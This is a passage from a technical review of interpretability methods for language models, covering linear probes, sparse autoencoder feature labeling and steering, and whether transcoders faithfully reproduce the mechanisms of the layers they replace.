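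A model might represent a property early in training and learn to use it only later. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a delay in Pythia, a family of models released with checkpoints, or copies saved during training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. At every size, linear probes could read the correct answer to simple tasks almost perfectly by step 1,000, but the models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

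Steering along the probe's direction improved the answers in only one of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000. It made the answers worse in four early combinations, and in the other 43 its effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions. Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they become causal. The evidence better supports the claim that they become readable than the claim that they later become causal, because steering still had no clear benefit at the end of training, when the models' answers were much better. Xun's preregistered tests for a trend with model size or training time were also inconclusive.

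Training may have contributed little to the probes' early success, as with the sentiment probes that did no better on BERT than on randomized copies of it. Comparing probes on Pythia after 1,000 training steps with probes on randomized copies of Pythia would show how much those steps added.

The steering results could also mean that the models used the same information through other directions, since Xun added only one direction at one place in the network. Jiang's experiments make this a serious possibility, because models that barely reacted to losing a single direction failed once everything a linear probe could read was erased. Repeating that fuller erasure at each Pythia checkpoint would better test when the models begin to depend on what the probes can read.

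## Sparse autoencoder features: what activates them and what they do

Researchers who train a probe decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabeled activations, so researchers have to label each feature afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it. Many then use the label to predict what strengthening or removing the feature will do.

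### How features get their labels

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activities z₁, z₂, …, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂, … in proportion to those activities:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

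‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation with few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions replace the second term with a limit on how many features can be active at once.

Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss includes the model's output. The encoder determines when a feature is active, but the feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use it.

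*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical labeling procedure. For each feature, the researchers collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a short label, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini read the label and 100 test texts, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

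The score measures how well a label predicts the feature's activity, but a wrong label can still score highly. Suppose a feature responds to the word "wait", and 45 of the 50 texts that activate it describe someone reconsidering a plan. The label "reconsidering a plan" will be right about those 45 texts and about nearly all of the 50 random ones, since few random texts describe that, so it will score about 0.95. Texts that contain "wait" but no change of plan, or a change of plan but no "wait", would reveal the mistake, but the test includes very few of them. Nobody changes the feature's activity at any stage, so even a perfect score provides no evidence about the feature's effect, in line with what Guo and colleagues proved about recordings in general.

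These problems are older than SAEs. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT varied with the dataset used to identify it, which they called an interpretability illusion (cited in Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested explanations of neurons by intervening and found little causal effect even for high-confidence explanations (cited in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*).

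### Reasoning features that respond to familiar phrases

Several groups have compared SAE feature activity on chains of thought with activity on other text, and interpreted the features that differed most as reasoning features. But chains of thought also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features respond to the reasoning or to its usual wording.

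They began by selecting features in the same way as the earlier studies. They sampled 1,000 texts each from two collections of written-out reasoning and from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and recorded each feature's highest activity in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning texts − average on other texts) / standard deviation

and kept the top 100. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, covering six models. In the 14 combinations they describe in most detail, the average d of the selected features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which is a medium to large difference by the usual conventions.

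Ma and colleagues next found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Some versions put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text or used them to replace random words. Others inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Each feature was classified by the version that raised its activity most. Between 45 and 90 percent of the selected features showed at least a small increase (d of 0.2 or more), and 23 to 66 percent showed a large one (0.8 or more) in the 14 main combinations. The results show that inserting these tokens is enough to activate many of the features, though the features could also respond to reasoning.

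That left features that the inserted tokens hardly affected. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them, with up to 20 from each combination. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the feature's favorite tokens and some texts that activated it strongly, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- **Text without reasoning that fits the guess.** This counted if the feature's activity exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
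- **Paraphrases of the reasoning texts that activated the feature most.** These counted if the feature's activity fell below 5 percent of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. It then judged whether each feature was a genuine reasoning feature and rejected all 248. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others on formal phrases such as "We are given".

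This is good evidence against the simple label "reasoning" for these features, but the criteria are strict. A search with ten rounds might find three exceptions to almost any feature's label, so it would help to know how often the procedure rejects features whose labels nobody disputes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that the model may spread reasoning over many features, none of which would pass alone.

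They also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three highest-ranked features, adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Steering | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

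Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal, but a drop from 37.9 to 13.6 percent is large. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent. A score well below that suggests that steering at this strength damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the features do at normal strength.

Better scores wouldn't have shown that the label was correct either. A feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and the model might then go back and check its work. The feature would improve the answers without representing any reasoning, because the written word would trigger an ability the model already had.

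### Why sparsity may favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. They model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is a fixed direction for a cue, such as the word "wait", and g is the rest of the content. Because people can express the same reasoning in many ways, g varies from text to text and has no preferred direction among k − 1 dimensions. In the model, the SAE already has a feature for v and one for each of those dimensions, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty alone.

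The penalty moves every feature activity toward zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller activity to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so each activity loses 0.2. The cue's activity falls from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64 percent of its squared length. The content is equally strong on average, but each of its components gets smaller as the number of dimensions grows.

| Dimensions of varied content | Typical size of one component | Squared length kept, content | Squared length kept, cue |
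|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 64% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 64% |

The theorem puts a limit on how much of the content survives. Its expected squared length after encoding is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

This shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of active features.

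The theorem depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If some part of the activation were the same whenever a model backtracks, however it phrases the thought, an SAE could keep that part as easily as it keeps the word "wait". The theorem explains why SAEs would miss reasoning if this assumption holds, but it doesn't establish that the assumption is true. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

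### Detecting reasoning without the usual words

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to build SAEs that depend less on individual words. They point out that "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without backtracking. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation at one token, so it has to use some of its few active features to represent wording and formatting. Their SAEs instead take as input the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average, and another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document, which should favor information the two chunks share.

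They trained these SAEs and two token-level ones on the same billion tokens of text, using activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking, they searched each SAE for the feature that best detected it and set the detection threshold before the final test. The test included passages rewritten to keep the reasoning but remove the verbal cues. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages without cues, compared with under 5 percent for both token-level SAEs. It also flagged few of the passages that kept the cues but not the reasoning.

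The poor results of the token-level SAEs support Ma and colleagues' findings with a different method and model. The Mean-Chunk result suggests that the problem comes partly from how people train SAEs and isn't a limit on what a single feature can detect. Still, the Mean-Chunk feature missed a third of the cue-free passages, so it might well fail Ma and colleagues' test, which looks for a few exceptions rather than an overall rate. One of the token-level SAEs detected reasoning best on the original passages, which still contained their cues.

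Better detection doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Wang and colleagues also steered with 1,000 features from each SAE, and Mean-Chunk's features moved the text toward their labels most effectively. But they kept each feature's best score across several steering strengths, and the test didn't measure whether removing the backtracking feature stops the model from backtracking. It isn't obvious how to test removal, because the feature describes an average over many tokens, while the model works with a separate activation for each token.

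### Good scores from partly random SAEs

Labels and benchmark scores can show that an SAE has found the model's own features only if they are much worse for an SAE that couldn't have found them. Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of SAE reproduced about 71 percent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong features.

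For real activations, they trained three restricted baseline SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for one common type of SAE.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
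|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs on label accuracy, 0.69 against 0.72 on concept detection, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three results. Across all the SAEs they tested repeatedly, the fully trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

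The label score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The baseline that scored 0.87 had a fully trainable encoder, which makes its score less surprising. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. A feature can therefore have a high label score even if its decoder direction has changed little from its random starting point. People steer with the decoder directions, so a good label is weak evidence that steering will do what the label suggests.

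The causal editing test uses pairs of prompts about cities. The experimenter encodes the activation for "Paris", replaces the values of some features with their values for "Tokyo", and decodes the result. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the SAE with a fixed random decoder, which scored 0.55, was barely better than no edit.

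The tie comes from the decoder that could move, and a minimum cosine of 0.8 allows considerable movement. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore have turned the features a good part of the way toward something useful. The editing score fell to 0.71 at a minimum cosine of 0.9 and to 0.68 at 0.95, which fits this explanation. Korznikov and colleagues favor a different explanation, in which the encoder learns to pick good combinations from a large set of nearly random directions.

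Under either explanation, a good editing score doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. It also gives little evidence about individual features, because the test trains a mask to choose which ones to swap, and the mask can choose a great many. In a similar test on the same model and layer, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026) found that the mask selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the type of SAE. With that many directions available, an experimenter can build a useful edit even if no single direction matches its label.

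The tie doesn't imply that trained features have no effect, that their labels are wrong, or that the model treats random directions like any others. Two SAEs can support equally good edits even if one contains many individually meaningful features and the other contains none. Telling them apart would require testing individual features against predictions based on their labels. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

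### A disclaimer feature that changes the model's voice

Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers should instead vary the strength, steer with several features together and compare the results with those from random directions. Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but…". They asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and generated 96 answers at each steering strength.

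| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature made disclaimers rarer. If the label described the feature's effect, they should have become more common, or at least no rarer. At +500 the model also began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for endless loops and very short outputs flagged none of the answers at +500.

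A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Without steering, 97 percent of the model's answers contained a disclaimer. Steering at a strength of −200, about a quarter of the typical length of an activation, reduced this to 61 percent. It also raised the share of answers using a collective "we" from 6 percent to 100 percent. The text was as varied as before, and 89 percent of the answers passed the stricter check. The label correctly predicts that suppressing the feature reduces disclaimers, but it does not predict the switch to "we".

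The change of voice may not reflect anything the feature normally does. An SAE feature's activity can't be negative, so subtracting a large multiple of its direction can push an activation past the point where the feature is absent, into a state the model may never reach in ordinary use. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also based the labels on their own collection of model answers, and a larger and more varied set of texts might have led to a broader label. They searched 50 features in Qwen for further cases, using a rule set in advance, and found none. But Qwen's text deteriorated at the steering strengths where its style began to change, so they don't estimate how common such cases are.

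Steering with one feature at a time can also miss what that feature contributes alongside others. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a moderate strength left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three together, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". It did this in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. It never did so in 360 outputs with other sets of three features suppressed, though some of those sets damaged the text in other ways. But in Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing a single feature more strongly did about as much damage as suppressing three, so part of the joint effect may come from the larger size of the change.

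### Features that matter without having one effect

A short label works best if a feature has roughly the same effect wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts, recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and checking whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts. Among features that the city test had selected, they did for 5 of 7,715 in one type of SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third. Between 14 and 36 percent had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions.

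SAE features can still affect the model's behavior. Hoang and colleagues also looked for features that help the model follow rules given in the prompt. In one task, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, so that "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The model has to pick out the trigger words from unrelated ones and give the right label. They selected features that were active in at least 90 percent of the examples, across many different prompts. One SAE had nine such features. On examples the model had originally answered correctly, removing all nine reduced accuracy to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features with similar activity reduced it to 93.6 percent on average.

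The nine features passed a demanding test of necessity as a group, even though Hoang and colleagues had selected them only by their activity. But almost none of the features the researchers found for such tasks changed the output in a consistent direction. That makes sense for a feature that helps the model carry out an operation on whatever the prompt contains. A feature that helps copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its label would have to describe the operation, and a test for one word in the output would miss the effect.

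These results come from one layer of one small model, and more than half of the features in the largest group showed no pattern that the method could classify. Still, they suggest that when steering with a feature gives mixed results, an experimenter should consider whether the feature's effect depends on the context before concluding that it has no effect.

### Choosing features by their effects

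Researchers can measure a feature's effects directly rather than infer them from its activity, which may be an unreliable guide. In 2025, Arad and colleagues distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which change what it writes in a way that people can understand. They scored each feature on both roles and found that features rarely scored high on both. Other researchers have proposed labeling features by their effects on the output. Such a label may predict the results of steering better, but it needn't describe the texts that activate the feature, so monitoring for the feature would still require a label based on activity.

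Jørgensen and Hansen used this work to revisit a finding from AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, that simple methods steer models better than SAE features do. They suspected that this result was partly due to AxBench's automatically written labels, so they instead matched features to tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They gave a feature the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active in many posts with that tag and few without it. They also discarded features with a low score on Arad and colleagues' output measure.

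They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the selected features while it followed unrelated instructions. A language model rated whether each response was fluent, followed the instruction and included the topic. On several of the sites, the features did about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done on the benchmark, and much better than SAEs had done originally. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better overall.

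The output score contributed only modestly. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen chose by activity alone also steered well, which surprised them, since a correlation with a tag doesn't guarantee any effect. The gain seems to have come mostly from matching features and labels better. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature and used tags that were simpler than the original labels. The simpler tags improved prompting too, but the gap between steering and prompting had mostly closed on the measure of how well responses included the topic, so simpler tags don't explain the whole improvement.

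Activity may have been a better guide here than in the other studies because of the kind of label. A label such as "baseball" names a topic, and a feature that is active in text about baseball may well make such text more likely. "Reasoning" and "copying" name things a model does, which it can do with almost any words. Even for topics, it is unclear whether Gemma relies on its baseball feature when it writes about baseball without steering, because Jørgensen and Hansen steered with the features but didn't remove them.

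## Transcoders: matching a model's output by a different mechanism

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the network computed it. To follow a computation from one feature to the next, researchers have to trace it through an MLP, where thousands of neurons each respond nonlinearly. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tried replacing the MLP with a readable stand-in. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input:

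ŷ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x − tᵢ)

Here x is the layer's input, ŷ is the predicted output, and feature i reads from the direction eᵢ and writes along the direction dᵢ. ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. As with an SAE, training penalizes both errors and active features.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that moving from SAEs to transcoders was a bigger change than most researchers, Olah included, realized at the time. SAE features describe an activation the network has already produced. The description may be awkward, but if the features are readable and add up to the activation, they don't mislead anyone about what it contains. A transcoder computes the layer's output itself, and may do so differently from the original layer, just as two programs can sort the same list by different algorithms.

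A stand-in is mechanistically faithful if it works by the same causal mechanism as the part of the network it replaces. A low error on ordinary text shows only that the stand-in accurately predicts that part's output on such text.

Olah points out that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model's mechanism, since it replaces only one layer and has to match the real activations there. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. Even within one layer, though, a transcoder can match the activations by a somewhat different mechanism.

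### A feature for one data point

Olah's example is a layer that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this layer on lists in which each number was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. They learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, using the list p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature that contributes

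p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. It is active on p and writes p, so Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they were no longer active on p. The original layer treats p like any other list, so the transcoder had memorized something that the layer had not.

A smaller version shows the consequences. Take lists of three numbers, none of them negative, so that the correct output is the list itself. The true mechanism has one unit per number. A rival mechanism computes

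yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − the other two numbers) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

where the second term is a single datapoint unit that writes to all three outputs.

| Input | Correct output | Active units, true mechanism | Output of the rival | Active units, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1 |
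| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If nearly all the training data look like the first two rows, the rival has almost no error and uses fewer active units. Training will therefore favor it, even though it fails completely on the last row.

A transcoder memorizes a data point in this way only if the point recurs in its training data and the training penalizes active features. Without that penalty, handling p with one feature instead of three has no advantage. When Olah varied the repetition and the penalty, the amount of memorization depended on their product. Both conditions are easy to meet in practice, because large text collections contain many repeated passages. But language models also memorize some of those passages, and in those cases a datapoint feature accurately describes the model. Finding such a feature in a transcoder therefore doesn't show whether the model or the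 transcoder did the memorizing.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The true mechanism and the rival give the same output at (1, 1, 1), but they respond differently to small changes. Lowering the first input by 0.1 lowers only the first output in the true mechanism, but all three in the rival. A layer's Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one slope for every pair of input and output. At (1, 1, 1) the true Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the rival's has ones everywhere.

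Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing whole Jacobians would take a great deal of computation for a real model. Instead, one can multiply the MLP's and the transcoder's Jacobians by a random vector v and penalize ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², which takes little computation and is equivalent on average to comparing the whole Jacobians. Comparing slopes would also have detected the rival functions in Guo and colleagues' proof, even though those functions matched every recorded output.

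In the absolute-value example, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. One of two weaknesses Olah describes is that a transcoder can satisfy the Jacobian-matching penalty with features that have large weights but very high thresholds. These features contribute steep slopes but add little to the sparsity penalty because they are barely active. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features reduces the advantage of this solution.

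The second weakness is that a perfect match may be undesirable. Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several of them. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian will contain one strong pattern for that feature and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that reproduced the weak patterns would be copying a side effect of how the network stores information.

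Jacobian matching also compares slopes only at the training inputs, so it provides little information about inputs far from all of them. Olah presents the whole note as preliminary and the method as a sign that the problem can be reduced.

### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

Single-layer transcoders tend to produce long chains of near-identical features, because successive layers often strengthen the same information. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this by training cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. The average path length from the prompt to the model's answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

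They also noticed a drawback of the cross-layer transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this interaction. If the interaction occurs in the model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

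Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, examined this risk in a network whose mechanism they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. The inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). In words, it checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It takes two steps:

1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1).
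2. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h is 1 exactly when c and d differ. The value of i is 1 only when both sums are 1.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The other four activated on inputs in which a pair matched. Separate transcoders for the two layers also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real second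 layer does.

The sparsity penalty rewards the lookup table because a feature that is already active can write to another layer at little extra cost. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for each feature is proportional to

tanh(c · ‖W‖ · activity)

where c is a constant and W joins all the directions that the feature writes into one long vector. Suppose that each written direction has length 1 and that c times the activity is 1. Two separate features, one per layer, cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature that writes to both layers has a joined vector of length √2 and costs tanh(√2) = 0.89. The training objective includes nothing that favors keeping the intermediate step.

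Ablation shows that the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the real network. Setting the second-layer neuron to zero prevents the real network from ever outputting yes, although the transcoder showed no active features in that layer. This result alone may not count against the transcoder, because cross-layer transcoders are designed to let first-layer features account for the second layer's output. A more specific test leaves a, b, c and d unchanged and sets e, f, g and h to zero just before the second layer reads them. The real network again never outputs yes, because i becomes ReLU(−1) = 0. The lookup table reads only the original inputs, so it predicts no change.

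### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should attribute too much of the computation to early layers. Lange and colleagues found this pattern in two models. For GPT-2, they trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. For Gemma-2-2B, they used published transcoders and measured how much each layer's features contributed to the model's top prediction. Nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers in the cross-layer version, whereas they accumulated steadily with depth in the per-layer version.

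Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also suggest different accounts of the same behavior. Gemma has memorized the MIT software license and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed one group of features promoting words about selling and another promoting present-tense verbs. Steering with the second group changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to this group, and its circuit looked like pure memorization.

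This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 or Gemma. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent persistent information once, at the layer where it first appears, so even a faithful one would shift some contributions to early layers. A feature that persists through ten layers in the model can therefore look the same as a shortcut that skips nine of them. The model may also recite the license from a lookup table, in which case the per-layer transcoders are the misleading ones. The steering result doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show that the model depends on the verb features when it recites the license.

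### How closely transcoders follow the layers they replace

Researchers can test a transcoder without knowing the true circuit by making the same change to the model and to a stand-in built with the transcoder, then comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues needed such a test because they study each prompt with a stand-in that adds back the transcoder's errors. This correction makes the stand-in's activations and output match the model's exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right.

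Ameisen and colleagues perturbed an 18-layer model and its corrected stand-in and compared how later activations changed in each. The cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8 one layer after the perturbation, but it fell considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results, which counts somewhat against the idea that they are much more faithful than cross-layer ones. They also ablated features one at a time in the model. The stand-in's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The circuits therefore seem useful for generating hypotheses, particularly about effects a few layers away.

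A larger transcoder may predict a model's outputs better, but it doesn't necessarily match the model's mechanism better. On the same 18-layer model, a larger cross-layer transcoder reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately, but the direction of its response to perturbations matched the model's slightly less well. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that a transcoder's Jacobian also seemed to agree less closely with the real layer's with scale.

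Part of the difficulty comes from the transcoder's design, in which each active feature adds one simple pattern to the Jacobian, the product of the direction it writes and the direction it reads. A transcoder with 50 active features can therefore combine at most 50 such patterns, and a real MLP may need many more. Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing single features with sparsely active linear transformations, each of which can contribute many patterns. These matched the Jacobian better and were more stable as they grew, but each transformation was harder to interpret.

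In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured Jacobian agreement in published transcoders as the cosine similarity between the two tables of slopes, which is 1 when the tables are identical up to scale. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3.

Nearly all of the agreement came from "neuron features", whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single neuron in the original MLP. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. In a transcoder for a nearby layer of the same model, neuron features made up 9 percent of the dictionary but 64 percent of the feature activity.

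No transcoder with so few active features could reach 1, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the figure of 0.3 with a baseline. They kept only the most active neurons of the MLP itself, as many as the transcoder had active features. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models they examined, this baseline scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, so the limit on active features explains only part of the shortfall. They didn't test whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger changes, and their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less.

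Some neuron features also passed a causal test. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of neuron features involved in addition lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Features that don't match neurons may still describe something real. Some transcoder features represented specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented cleanly, and under one training method tens of thousands of unmatched features reappeared when training started from a different random seed. A low contribution to the Jacobian is a reason to test such a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is an artifact.

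Tests on a language model with known units are more favorable to transcoders. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. They then measured how well a transcoder and an SAE, each with 8,192 features, recovered the directions that one layer's neurons write. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

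Reproducing a computation therefore seems to recover the real units better than reconstructing its output does. The transcoder kept its advantage when its sparsity rule differed from the model's. But its match to the real units was only 0.709, which is far from exact and much lower than its 1 percent error in reproducing the layer's output would suggest.

Another response is to break up the model's own weights instead of training a replacement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts that add up to the originals. For each input, training marks some parts as unnecessary and requires the output to stay about the same when any combination of them is removed, including combinations chosen to change it as much as possible. This discourages parts dedicated to particular data points, because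 parts marked unnecessary for an input would disrupt its output when left in.

When they increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Further checks suggested that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones. The new method doesn't guarantee a faithful account either. Its output remained fairly close to the model's after a 20-step search for damaging removals, but not after a 160-step search.

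### Mechanisms that agree on every input

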